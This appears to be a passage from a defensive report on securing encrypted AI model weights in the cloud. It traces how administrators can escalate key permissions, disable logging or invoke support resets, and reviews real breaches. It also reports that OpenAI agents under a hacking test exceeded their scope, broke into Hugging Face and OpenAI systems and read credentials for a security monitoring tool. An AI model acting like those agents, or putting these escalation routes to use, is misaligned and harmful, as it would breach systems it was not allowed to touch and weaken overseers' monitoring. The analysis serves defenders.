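In the running example, the administrator role initially has no permission to decrypt the model file, but it can change who does. An outsider who hijacks it can give decryption rights to a role they control, request the file and receive readable weights, just as the loader role does. The missing permission may delay the theft by only a few minutes and doesn't prevent it.

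Encryption at rest is therefore no stronger than the developer's control over the rules for using the key. If three people can decrypt the weights and ten others can change who can decrypt them, the developer has to trust thirteen people.

Forcing an attacker to change the permissions still has some value. An employee who opens a file they already had access to can call it a mistake, but one who changed the permissions first will find that much harder to claim. The change also leaves a record before anyone reads the weights, which gives the developer a chance to react.

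### Where the account decides who can use a key

On AWS, four kinds of rule bear on who can decrypt with a key:

| Rule | What it decides | What someone who can change it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Key policy | Who may use and manage this key | The power to let any role decrypt |
| Permissions of a user or role | What that user or role may do in the account | The power to let a role decrypt, if the key policy accepts the account's permissions |
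| Grant | Whether one user, role or service may use one key | The power to let someone decrypt without editing any policy |
| Trust policy of a role | Who may take on the role | Everything the role can do |

AWS requires that at least one rule allows a request and that none forbids it. When the role and the key are in the same account, that works out as:

- may decrypt = (the key policy allows it, or a grant allows it, or the role's permissions allow it and the key policy accepts them) and no rule forbids it

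The trust policy doesn't appear in this formula because it applies earlier, when somebody asks to take on the role.

Grants are the least familiar of the four. AWS's own services often create them for short tasks and remove them afterwards. According to AWS, someone whose permission to create grants comes from a policy can hand out rights on the key that they don't hold themselves, including to people in other cloud accounts. AWS compares the security implications of this permission to those of permission to set the key policy. A developer who checks only who can edit the key policy will therefore miss some of the people who can give out access to the key.

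AWS lets customers limit this power with conditions. For example, its web console lets ordinary key users create grants only for AWS services, but key administrators have no such limit by default.

AWS also warns about tags, which are labels on keys, and aliases, which are alternative names for keys. A customer can write access rules that refer to them, such as one that lets a team use every key with a certain tag. Anyone who can edit the tags can then change who has access.

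### Why it isn't enough to name one role

Suppose the developer tightens the key policy so that only the loader role may decrypt, and permissions set elsewhere in the account no longer grant access to the key. The administrator can still write a new permission to decrypt there, but it has no effect.

However, the key policy names a role, and the role's trust policy lists who can take it on. AWS's *Update a role trust policy* explains that changing this list means editing the trust policy. An administrator who can add their own login to the loader role's trust policy can therefore decrypt the model file without changing the key policy.

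AWS does guard against a related trick, in which somebody deletes a trusted role and creates another with the same name. When a trust policy names a specific role, AWS stores that role's unique ID instead of its name, so the new role doesn't inherit the access. This helps against people who can replace roles but can't edit the trust policy, but not against an administrator, who can edit it.

Elastic's *AWS IAM Assume Role Policy Update* (2020) is a rule that raises an alert when someone changes a role's trust policy, which Elastic notes an attacker may do to gain the role's privileges. It raises an alert only the first time a particular user changes a particular role. This reduces false alarms, but a developer would do better to get an alert for every change to the loader role, since there should be very few.

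An administrator who runs the model servers may be able to read the weights without editing any permissions, because other programs they install there can use the loader role too. A review of who can decrypt the weights therefore has to cover who can install software on the servers, as well as the written permissions.

### What the default key policy gives away

The single statement in AWS's default key policy names the account's "root". AWS's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* explains that this means the account, not specifically the root user. The statement doesn't itself let any particular employee or program decrypt, but it makes permissions granted through the account's own permission system sufficient for any operation on the key.

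In the running example, the administrator therefore doesn't have to change the key policy, because adding a permission to any role is enough. Without the statement, the added permission would have no effect, although a permission that *forbids* someone to use the key takes effect with or without it.

When a customer creates a key in the web console, the console asks for a list of key administrators and a list of key users. According to AWS, it puts the account-wide statement first and adds the two lists after it. The administrator can therefore still give the right to decrypt to a role that isn't on the list of key users. The lists make these keys look safer, and a developer who enters the loader role as the only key user might reasonably think that no other role can decrypt.

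Key administrators' permissions are also broader than they may look. The policy lists them with wildcards, which cover every operation whose name starts with a certain word, so if AWS adds a new operation starting with that word, existing key administrators can use it automatically.

AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* recommends editing the default policy to give each person only the permissions they need. This is good advice for model weights because it removes the easiest route for a hijacked administrator and makes the key policy a fairly complete list of who has access. But it also creates a risk that nobody will be left who can manage the key.

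### The reset that undid a strict key policy

*KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024) gives the example of two administrators of one AWS account. One creates an encryption key whose policy names only that person as key administrator. The other has broad powers over the account but no rights on the key, and still gains full control of it.

The recovery process is the weak point. AWS Support can reset the policy on a key that no longer has a working administrator. According to Wittig, it checks that the key is unmanageable and that the request is genuine. An administrator with enough power over the account could influence the facts behind both checks. AWS staff would then hand over control of the key, believing they were helping a locked-out customer.

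A reset doesn't work on every key. The person needs several far-reaching permissions, the account needs a paid support plan, and the key policy must leave no other administrator in place. A key with the default policy statement doesn't meet the last condition, but an administrator could get into that key without a reset.

Wittig objected that the procedure exists at all, and said it "undermines my trust in KMS". Wittig did not claim to have discovered a secret flaw, and pointed out that the procedure had been discussed on AWS's own customer forum. AWS may have tightened its checks since January 2024.

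Without resets, a developer that accidentally deleted the only role able to manage its key could lose the use of a terabyte of weights. Wittig suggests either setting a restriction from outside the account on who can change its contact details, or giving up strict key policies and relying on the account's ordinary permissions. The first seems better for weights, since the second puts the key back under the administrator's control.

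### The same problem on Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's cloud separates managing a key vault (the control plane) from using the keys inside it (the data plane). The Key Vault Contributor role lets users manage vaults, and Microsoft's documentation said that it did not allow access to secrets, keys or certificates.

In many Azure key vaults, a user who couldn't read the contents could still grant themselves access. *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024), from the monitoring company Datadog, reports the company's test on a vault that used "access policies", the older of Azure's two permission systems. A test user with the Contributor role had no access to the contents at first. But the role could edit the vault's access policy, so the user added themselves to it and could then read everything.

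Datadog reported this to Microsoft on 25 October 2024. Six days later, Microsoft added a warning to its documentation, and on 11 November it replied that the behaviour "is not a vulnerability", because Contributors are supposed to be able to manage access policies. The software worked as Microsoft had designed it, but an administrator who trusted the description of the role would have given people more power than intended.

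The confusion persists despite the correction. The Azure China edition of Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets* still states that the Contributor role does not allow access to keys, but it also includes a warning that a Contributor can grant themselves that access.

Microsoft recommends its newer system, role-based access control, in which a Contributor can't grant access to keys. That requires a role that can assign other roles, mainly Owner or User Access Administrator, though a more limited role can assign a fixed set of key vault roles. The newer system also works with a service that makes privileged access expire automatically, so a hijacked login is less likely to have that access at any given moment.

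In 2026, Microsoft made the newer system the default for new vaults created through version 2026-02-01 or later of its management interface. Existing vaults keep their current system, even after the older versions of the interface retire on 27 February 2027, and Microsoft still fully supports access policies for customers who choose them. A developer with a vault from before the change therefore has to check which system it uses and, if necessary, move it to the newer one.

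A Contributor cannot move a vault back to the weaker permission system, because switching between the two systems requires the power to assign roles. An Owner has that power, and can either switch the vault or assign themselves the right to use the key.

Google Cloud separates managing keys from using them, much as AWS separates key administrators from key users, and the separation has the same limits. Google Cloud's *Permissions and roles* describes a Cloud KMS Admin role that manages keys but is not meant to perform cryptographic operations with them, which is why Google recommends it over the much broader Owner role. However, the role can also set a key's access policy, so its holder can give someone the right to decrypt.

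On Google Cloud, people can also inherit permissions on a key. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* explains that a role granted on a project, a folder of projects or the organisation also applies to all the keys inside it. The access policy on a single key can therefore be short while dozens of people have access through roles granted at higher levels.

On Azure and Google Cloud, an attacker may not need access to the key to read a stored model file because, as Tenable explained, a reader needs permission only on the file. An attacker who can edit storage permissions can grant themselves that permission without changing the key's rules. Developers on these clouds should therefore restrict who can change access to the storage area at least as tightly as who can change access to the key.

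### Who can change this rule?

To find out who could obtain the weights, a developer can start with the people and programs that can decrypt them today, then add everyone who could join that group by changing a rule. The developer repeats the second step until there is nobody left to add. The final group is often much larger than the list in the key policy.

In the running example, suppose the developer has removed the default statement and set up a third role, the *key manager*, which is now the only one that can edit the key policy. The questions then go as follows:

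1. Who can decrypt with the wrapping key? Only the loader role.
2. Who can change that? The key manager, who can edit the key policy.
3. Who can act as the loader or the key manager? Whoever their trust policies name.
4. Who can change those trust policies? The administrator role.

The developer has added a role and a stricter policy, but the administrator can still edit the permissions. Another rule could forbid the administrator to change the other two roles. But if that rule is part of the same account's permissions, the administrator can remove it.

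Permissions can stop an administrator only if they depend on a rule that the administrator can't change. If one role can edit every permission in an account, that rule has to come from outside the account, for example from a separate account for keys, an organisation-wide restriction or a requirement for a second person's approval. Somebody still controls these safeguards, but it can be a few people who rarely need to log in, rather than everyone who runs the account from day to day.

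AWS Support can reset a key policy, so the developer also depends on how carefully AWS staff check reset requests.

### How much warning a change gives

An attacker who has to edit permissions first leaves a more unusual record than one who hijacks the loader role. CloudTrail, AWS's activity logging service, records changes to key policies and every successful use of a key.

Changes to a key policy should be easy to pick out. AWS's *Creating a trail for your organization in the console* puts encryption, decryption and requests for data keys at more than 99% of all key events. Rarer actions, such as disabling or deleting a key, typically make up less than 0.5%. Policy changes are presumably among the rare ones, so a developer could have a person review each one.

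The key's own log doesn't always show a change in who can decrypt, though. Under the default key policy, the administrator gives a role permission to decrypt by editing the role, and a change to a trust policy is also a change to a role. A developer that watches only the key would see nothing unusual until someone with the new access used the key, so alerts need to cover changes to roles as well.

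By default, Google Cloud logs permission changes but not decryption. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* states that Google always records administrative activity, including permission changes, and that customers can't turn this off. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes decryption as reading data. Google leaves logs of data access off by default because they can be very large, according to Datadog's *Cloud Audit Logging should be configured to track admin activity*. A developer who hasn't turned them on could learn that someone had gained access to a key but not whether they had used it.

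An attacker who adds a permission can often use it before the change appears in the log. AWS says that a new grant usually takes effect throughout the system within a few seconds, though it can take several minutes, and that customers can avoid the wait. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, log entries arrive on average about five minutes after the event, but this is not guaranteed. AWS quoted 15 minutes until March 2023. Tracebit, a security company that uses these logs to detect intruders, found that waiting for log delivery was the largest part of its delay in detecting them.

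Whether five minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly the thief can copy the file. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so the copying time in seconds is 8,000 divided by the connection speed in gigabits per second. Suppose the log entry takes five minutes to arrive and the security team takes another ten to act, while the thief starts copying immediately:

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 TB | Share copied after 15 minutes |
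|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 11% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | All of it |

An alert could allow the developer to stop the slowest of these thefts before most of the weights were taken. In the other two, the developer would mainly learn from it what had happened. Limiting how fast data can leave the network would therefore make the alert considerably more useful.

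Developers could also automate the response, using tools AWS describes to reverse any unexpected change to the loader role's trust policy. The reversal may not be instant. AWS warns that a grant can keep working for a short time after someone revokes it, and in an emergency it may be safer to disable the key.

### When the attacker also controls the logs

An administrator who can edit every permission in an account can probably change its logging too. AWS customers can tell CloudTrail to leave all encryption key events out of a trail, an ongoing log that the customer sets up. This setting is useful because key events are so numerous, but AWS warns that it can obscure the use of keys and advises caution about who gets permission to change it. Turning the events back on later doesn't recover the ones the trail missed.

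CloudTrail logs changes to this setting, so the developer should treat a change to the logging, or a sudden drop in log entries, as an alarm in itself.

AWS also keeps an event history that doesn't depend on any trail. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, it covers the last 90 days of management events in each region, and nobody can alter it. This helps an investigation soon after a theft, but is less useful if the intruder stays hidden for more than 90 days.

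The better solution is to keep the logs under somebody else's control. AWS lets a company with several accounts set up one trail for all of them. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, people in an ordinary member account can see this trail but can't delete it, turn it off or change which events it records. If the model file is in such an account, an outsider who takes over the account's administrator role still can't stop the trail. This protection disappears if the outsider takes over the account that manages the whole organisation.

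Google doesn't let anyone disable administrative logs. This has a similar effect, at least for permission changes, and needs no extra setup, but either arrangement helps only if someone reads the logs.

### Locking the owner out

An attacker with the administrator role could block others from using the wrapping key as well as grant access to it. They could remove the loader role's permission, disable the key or schedule its deletion. The console's default settings let key administrators do all of this, though a developer can untick the right to delete keys. That is sensible for a key that protects weights, because the developer will rarely need to delete it in a hurry.

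Deleting a key is the most serious of these actions. Once the wrapping key is gone, nobody can unwrap the data key, so the developer can never read the model file again. If the thief has already copied the weights and the developer has no other copy, the thief has the only working copy.

AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and a key administrator can cancel the deletion during that time, according to an answer in a Stack Overflow thread started by the user Naveen. A developer whose servers suddenly can't load the model would probably notice in time. The wait helps less with an old backup encrypted under a separate key, because nobody may try to open it for months.

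A lockout through the key policy is easier to undo than a deletion. AWS recommends keeping the account's root in the policy so that the root user, which nobody can delete without closing the account, can restore access in exceptional circumstances. If an attacker has removed the root from the policy, the owner can still ask AWS Support for a reset, which is the procedure Wittig wanted AWS to abolish.

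Criminals have already used cloud encryption to lock owners out of their files, though by a different method. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025), by the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, described a campaign by an attacker it called Codefinger. Halcyon knew of two victims. Codefinger used leaked or stolen AWS credentials to re-encrypt the victims' stored files with a key that only Codefinger held, then set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note.

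Codefinger relied on a feature that lets customers supply their own encryption key with each request. AWS uses the key and then discards it, logging only a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the key. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* stressed that the attackers had exploited no flaw in its service. They had valid credentials, and AWS said that it struggles to tell valid use from malicious use in such cases, but that its automatic defences had stopped a high percentage of attempts.

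The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) said victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, a setting that keeps old versions of a file when someone overwrites it. Halcyon said there was no known way to recover the data without paying, which is true of the re-encrypted files, but a victim with an earlier copy doesn't need to decrypt them.

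Unlike an attacker who edits key permissions, Codefinger needed only permission to read and write files, not an administrator's powers or control of the victim's wrapping key. AWS couldn't undo the damage because it never kept the attacker's key, whereas after a key policy lockout it still has the wrapping key and can restore access. The campaign Halcyon described was extortion, in which the attacker has to announce themselves, while someone stealing weights would usually prefer to stay unnoticed.

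Even so, the attacker could read the files, and the same credentials would have allowed an ordinary theft. A strict key policy might have helped. On AWS, re-encrypting a file requires permission to decrypt it, so stolen credentials without that permission would not have been enough for this method. The attacker could still have overwritten the files with other data.

AWS has since turned off the feature in most places. It reasoned that the feature had no practical security benefit once AWS's key management service arrived a few months after it in 2014. According to *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), AWS began disabling the feature in April 2026 for all new general-purpose storage areas, and for existing ones in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. Accounts that already used the feature keep it on their existing storage areas. The change makes Codefinger's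 method harder to repeat, but it only changes a default setting, so a developer still has to check who in the account can turn the feature back on.

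## What have real account compromises shown?

The intruders in the cases below took password backups, government email, cloud credentials and computing time. None of the cases is a confirmed theft of frontier model weights, but the intruders got past the same kinds of login and permission checks that protect the 1 TB file in the running example. The victims or investigators published enough detail to compare the cases. The useful details in each are what the victim had encrypted, where the keys were, which account the intruder used, which control failed and what the intruder got.

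### LastPass, 2022

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's logins in an encrypted vault. In 2022, a thief copied its backups from S3 and got past the encryption on them by collecting the keys and credentials that LastPass's engineers used. That makes it the closest public match to the theft of encrypted weights.

LastPass encrypted the backups with a key that it supplied to AWS itself, using the same feature that Codefinger later abused. AWS doesn't keep such keys, so LastPass had to store this one. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), a decision by the UK's data protection regulator, reading the backups took three secrets:

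- The *storage key* encrypted the backups. LastPass kept an encrypted copy of it in a source code repository.
- The *decryption key* unlocked the storage key. Four senior engineers had it in their company password vaults.
- An AWS *access key* opened the storage area.

The decryption key was in only one other place, a separate system that coordinated backups, according to an extract from LastPass's incident report in My TechDecisions.

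A thief who copied the source code would get only an encrypted key. The arrangement was still weak because at least one engineer's vault contained both the access key and the decryption key.

The thief used two accounts. In August 2022, they compromised a software developer's work laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, including the encrypted storage key. They also broke into the home computer of one of the four engineers, through a known flaw in a media program that the engineer had installed for personal use. Malware recorded the engineer's master password, and the thief got around the second login step and opened the vault. (The ICO couldn't rule out that different people carried out the two break-ins.)

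Replacing a stolen credential does little good if the thief can read where the new one is kept. LastPass replaced its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August, within days of the laptop break-in, but believed that the storage key was still safe because the stolen copy was encrypted. On 20 August, the thief exported the contents of the engineer's vault. The vault presumably held the new access keys, since the thief went on copying backups for another month.

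The ICO fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283 for two failures. LastPass let senior staff open their company vaults on personal devices and link their work and personal accounts so that one master password opened both. The ICO accepted that requiring company devices wouldn't have removed the risk, because the laptop in the other break-in was a company one. Even with both failures fixed, individual engineers would still have held both the access key and the decryption key, which is probably the more serious weakness for a developer protecting weights.

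An AWS alert exposed the laptop break-in on 11 August, when the intruder tried to use permission commands that the developer's account was not allowed to run. The theft of the backups was harder to detect because the thief had valid credentials. Logging and alerts were on, but LastPass said that the unusual behaviour became clear only in retrospect, as quoted in Packet Storm's *LastPass Says Employees Home Computer Was Hacked And Corporate Vault Stolen*. AWS raised another alert on 15 October, but it took 18 days to reach LastPass's security team because of confusion between LastPass and its sister company GoTo over who should handle it. The delay probably made little difference to the backups, because the last recorded copying was on 22 September.

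The LastPass thief got readable email addresses and IP addresses for 1.6 million customers in the UK alone, along with names, phone numbers or postal addresses for smaller groups. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), by LastPass's chief executive, also lists a stolen database containing data that customers' login codes depend on. LastPass had encrypted the database and stored its key separately, but the thief took both the database and the key.

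The thief also copied the password vaults of about 1.2 million UK customers. Apart from website addresses, the contents stayed encrypted, because only the customer's master password can unlock them and LastPass never has it. In its summary of the case, ICO (2025) found no evidence that the thief had decrypted the passwords. But LastPass warned that the thief could keep guessing master passwords, and weak ones take far fewer guesses.

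A developer can't protect its weights the way LastPass protected the vaults, because the developer's own servers need readable weights. LastPass can store a vault without being able to read it, since the customer's device does the decrypting. Weights are more like the customer records, which the thief could decrypt because LastPass could.

Keeping the storage key in a key management service would have stopped the thief from taking the key, but the thief could still have used it through the engineer's credentials if they included permission to decrypt.

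### Storm-0558, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, without needing the users' passwords. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts.

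When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system gives them a token, a short digital statement of who they are, signed with a key. Microsoft's email service checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with a copy of the key can therefore forge a token in another person's name, and the email service will accept it.

Encrypting the stored email makes no difference to this attack, because an email service returns readable messages to anyone it authenticates as the mailbox's owner. The attack depended on Storm-0558's copy of the signing key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. The Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group got the key, even after investigating 46 hypotheses.

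Microsoft said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, an overlooked kind of copy that can also contain model weights. It corrected that statement in March 2024 because it had found no evidence of a dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure signing system by mistake and that Storm-0558 had found it using an engineer's hijacked account. Storm-0558 did hijack an engineer's account in 2021, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. It also found no evidence of a malicious insider.

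No user's account had to be hijacked in the usual sense for the 2023 intrusion, because the group forged the logins. Several controls failed at Microsoft:

- It stopped replacing consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys.
- A flaw in its software let a consumer key sign tokens for work accounts.
- It had no check that would have caught tokens its own identity system had never issued.

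The Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked. This suggests the risk varies between providers, though a customer would struggle to judge it from outside.

The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and got into 503 personal accounts in addition to the accounts at the 22 organisations. With the key and the software flaw, it could have opened almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft thought the group had limited itself to avoid detection.

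The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It paid for a premium licence that recorded each time someone opened mail, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual access. Few if any other victims had those logs. The Commerce Department couldn't review what the group had done, because Microsoft hadn't collected those records for customers without the licence. A developer that leaves logs of file reads or decryption turned off, as they are by default on some clouds, would have the same problem after a theft of weights.

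Microsoft invalidated the key in late June. The group almost immediately started phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that the forged logins had stopped working.

For the developer in the running example, a forged login would be worse than a stolen one. Hardware security keys, the main defence against hijacking at SL2, protect the login step, which a forged token skips. If an intruder could forge the identity of the loader role, the storage service and the key management service would both check the role's permissions correctly, and the intruder would still get the weights.

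The Board said the stolen key could have opened other cloud applications that trusted it, but Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only on email. The Board doesn't show that the attack would have worked on weights stored in Azure. The case shows that a developer relies on its provider to protect the signing keys used for every login, as well as the wrapping key that protects the file's encryption key.

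### Eight minutes to administrator

On 28 November 2025, an intruder used an exposed credential to gain administrator rights in a company's AWS account within eight minutes. Brucato and Clark (2026) reported the case for the cloud security company Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, without naming the victim.

AWS encrypts the secrets and new files that customers store with it, so the intruder needed permissions rather than encryption keys, as in the running example. The intruder started with valid test credentials left in a public storage area alongside data for AI models. The credentials belonged to a user who could view much of the account and change the code of small automated programs in it. One program ran with administrator permissions, so changing its code was enough to obtain an administrator's credentials.

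The victim had published a working credential and given a routine program far more access than it needed. The account the attacker started from wasn't an administrator, so a review of administrator rights alone would have missed the route. The test from the last section would have found it, because it covers who can act as each powerful role and who can change that access.

Brucato and Clark counted 19 identities in the attack, made up of five user accounts and 14 role sessions. The sessions used only six different roles, so the intruder used 11 distinct users and roles. One of the five user accounts was a new administrator that the intruder had created, so revoking the original credential would not have been enough to remove the intruder.

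The intruder collected stored secrets, source code, logs and internal files. They also ran the victim's paid AI models and started an expensive server, then shut it down after five minutes.

The evidence that an AI system helped is indirect but fairly persuasive. The intruder's code looked machine-written and referred to an online code repository that doesn't exist, and some of the account numbers the intruder tried were obvious placeholders. The eight minutes matter to a defender whether or not an AI was involved.

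With AWS's average log delay of five minutes, the victim could have seen only about the first three minutes of activity by the time this intruder had administrator rights. Suppose the same intruder had broken into the running example, had started copying the model file after eight minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, and faced a security team that needed ten minutes to act on an alert:

| What triggers the alert | When the team acts | Share of the file already copied |
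|---|---|---|
| The intruder's first action | 15 minutes | About half |
| The new administrator credentials | 23 minutes | All of it |

An alert on the earlier, less serious activity would therefore be much more useful, even though it would produce more false alarms. Brucato and Clark recommend watching for accounts that suddenly list resources across many services, which this intruder did before gaining any new rights. With so little time, the first response probably has to be automatic, such as suspending the credential until a person reviews it.

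The eight-minute figure comes from one badly configured account, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks. An attacker should need longer to get through a leading developer's account. But a developer whose plan depends on a person reading an alert and phoning a colleague has very little time to spare.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had not intended them to attack a real company, and said they had been looking for solutions to the test.

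Encryption at rest offered little protection here because the agents were running their own code on live servers. Those servers held working credentials, as servers usually do when they need to reach storage, databases and other machines. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took cloud, database, messaging, code-repository and cluster credentials (a cluster is a group of servers managed together). The affected servers were in four regions.

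The agents started with ordinary Hugging Face user accounts, whose credentials people had left exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 credentials that allowed changes to data on the site. The main failure was in the software that processes uploaded datasets, where flaws let a dataset run code on Hugging Face's servers. The agents then used credentials on those servers to get into other systems.

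OpenAI's technical report said that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. It said they also downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and found no tampering with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reported access to five datasets, all belonging to customers, and one database.

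The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, which is more directly relevant to frontier weights. They gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached cloud secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Such credentials might let an intruder interfere with the monitoring, though Axios didn't report that the agents had done so.

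Neither company has announced a theft of frontier weights. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the activity and said it would further control access to model weights in general. An intruder got administrator rights inside a leading developer's research systems, but the incident doesn't show that those rights would have given access to the weights.

OpenAI staff had a chance to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted them to unusual activity in the company's research environment. They traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI has since said that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The mistake is understandable because strange behaviour is expected in a hacking test, but staff could dismiss a theft for the same reason if it looked like an experiment.

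These agents began inside the developer's research environment with limited permissions, much like a junior employee, but they worked in large numbers and through the weekend. None of the four starting positions described earlier quite fits them. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. A developer's list of possible thieves should therefore include its own models, whatever their goals.

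The speed of the attack also affected the clean-up. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's questions about attack code from an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

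### Stealing the use of a model

Criminals steal access to a model more often than they steal its weights. They take over an account that can use paid models, then run up charges on it or sell the access. Security companies call this LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Google's incident response firm Mandiant, described fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands and underground markets for model credentials. There is no known comparable open market for stolen frontier weights.

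The intruder in the eight-minute case did this too, using nine models from companies including Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The intruder never had the models' weights, because the cloud service kept them on its own servers and returned only answers. Encrypting the weights therefore doesn't prevent this kind of theft, and it doesn't prevent distillation either.

| | Stolen model access | Stolen weights |
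|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | An account that can send the model questions | An account that can read and decrypt the file, or can grant itself that permission |
| Who supplies the hardware | The victim or its cloud provider | The thief |
| What the victim loses | Money, until somebody notices | Control of the model |
| Does withdrawing the credentials end it? | Yes, once the victim has found all of them | No, if the thief has finished copying |

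Hardware probably explains much of why account hijacking is more common than weight theft. Running a trillion-parameter model takes a large amount of memory and expensive chips, whereas a stolen account gives access to a model already running on someone else's hardware. A criminal who wants cheap answers has little reason to steal the weights, but a state that wants to run the model in private or remove its safeguards has much more. The large number of LLMjacking cases is therefore poor evidence of how often anyone tries to steal weights.

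Real account compromises show that people regularly lose control of cloud credentials and that others buy them. If a developer's stolen credential allows more than using a model, someone who wants the weights could buy the credential rather than steal it themselves.

### What can be inferred about weights?

In each case, the intruder got valid credentials, forged them, or ran code on a server that already had them. Nobody is known to have broken a modern cipher or extracted a key from a hardware security module, which fits the low scores Nevo and colleagues gave those routes. But a handful of published cases can't show how often each route works.

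The time that defenders took to notice is more troubling for a developer that relies on catching a thief in the act:

| Case | Known access began | Defenders noticed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass backups | 19 August 2022 | 2 November 2022 | 75 days |
| Storm-0558 | 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 31 days |
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July 2026 | 13–16 July 2026 | 2–5 days |
| OpenAI's systems, renewed activity | 13 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | 6 days |

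Any of these periods would have been long enough to copy the 1 TB model file, even at 1 gigabit per second. The last two are shorter, but the agents in those cases made little effort to be slow or quiet. A careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A developer needs to limit the total amount of data that any one account can send out, as well as the speed, because a thief may have time to copy it slowly. LastPass dated the copying of its main database to between 8 and 22 September, according to Alberta OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by the Canadian province's privacy regulator. In two weeks, a thief could copy 1 TB at under 7 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

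The cases don't show whether an intruder with similar access would have reached a leading developer's weights. Emails and credentials are small, and many people and programs need them for daily work. A developer can keep weights on fewer machines and allow fewer ways to move data off them. If those restrictions work as intended, the credentials that opened a mailbox or an ordinary research server wouldn't open the model file.

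These compromises also show how hard it can be to find out afterwards what a thief took, or how. Microsoft couldn't say how its signing key had left its systems, even with full access to them. LastPass first announced that its August break-in had exposed no customer data, but learned months later that the thief had used that break-in to get the backups. A developer that finds an intruder in its account may also be unable to say for certain whether the weights were copied, especially if it wasn't recording who read the file.

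## How does the problem change when the thief is an insider?

The intruders in the last section had to steal, find or forge credentials before they could reach anything. An employee who decides to steal the weights already has a working login issued by the developer, and the key management service handles that employee's requests the same way it did before.

### What an insider starts with

Because insiders have valid access, they can skip the exploration that can expose an outsider. LastPass got its first alert because an intruder tried commands that the hijacked account had no permission to run. The account's real owner would probably have known its limits. The intruder in the eight-minute case listed resources across many services to see what the victim had, which an engineer who works in the account every day doesn't need to do.

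An insider who already knows where the copies of the weights are can go straight to the least protected one, while an outsider has to search for them, which leaves entries in the log.

Insiders also usually have a plausible reason for what they do, which is probably their hardest advantage to counter. A researcher who loads the model file late at night may be running an experiment, and editing roles is part of an administrator's job. Even when monitoring flags something odd, colleagues may explain it away, as OpenAI's staff did when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

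Insiders have one disadvantage, because the logs can lead to a person the company knows and the police can find. RAND recommends deterring theft by telling employees that the company monitors how they use the weights. That warning does little to deter a hacker abroad using somebody else's account.

Some insiders may not realise whom they are helping. According to RAND, a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. The recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that their help will slow it down. A recruiter may also start by asking for a small favour and later threaten to expose it. Employees therefore need a way to report an approach early, even if they have already done something they regret.

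### Why the same limits hinder a hijacker

A hijacker acts with the employee's permissions, so narrowing those permissions restricts both the hijacker and the employee. If the developer in the running example stops a researcher from using the loader role, neither the researcher nor anyone who steals the researcher's login can read the model file.

This applies to limits on what an account can do, but not to every measure against insiders:

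| Measure | Against an employee who turns thief | Against an outsider using the employee's account |
|---|---|---|
| Letting fewer people read the weights | Helps | Helps |
| Limiting how much data an account can take out | Helps | Helps |
| Requiring a second person's approval | Helps, unless the two collude | Helps, unless the outsider controls both accounts |
| Background checks and regular screening | Helps somewhat | No effect |
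| Hardware security keys at login | No effect | Helps |

A developer with a limited budget should probably start with the measures in the first two rows, because they work even if it has misjudged which kind of thief it faces.

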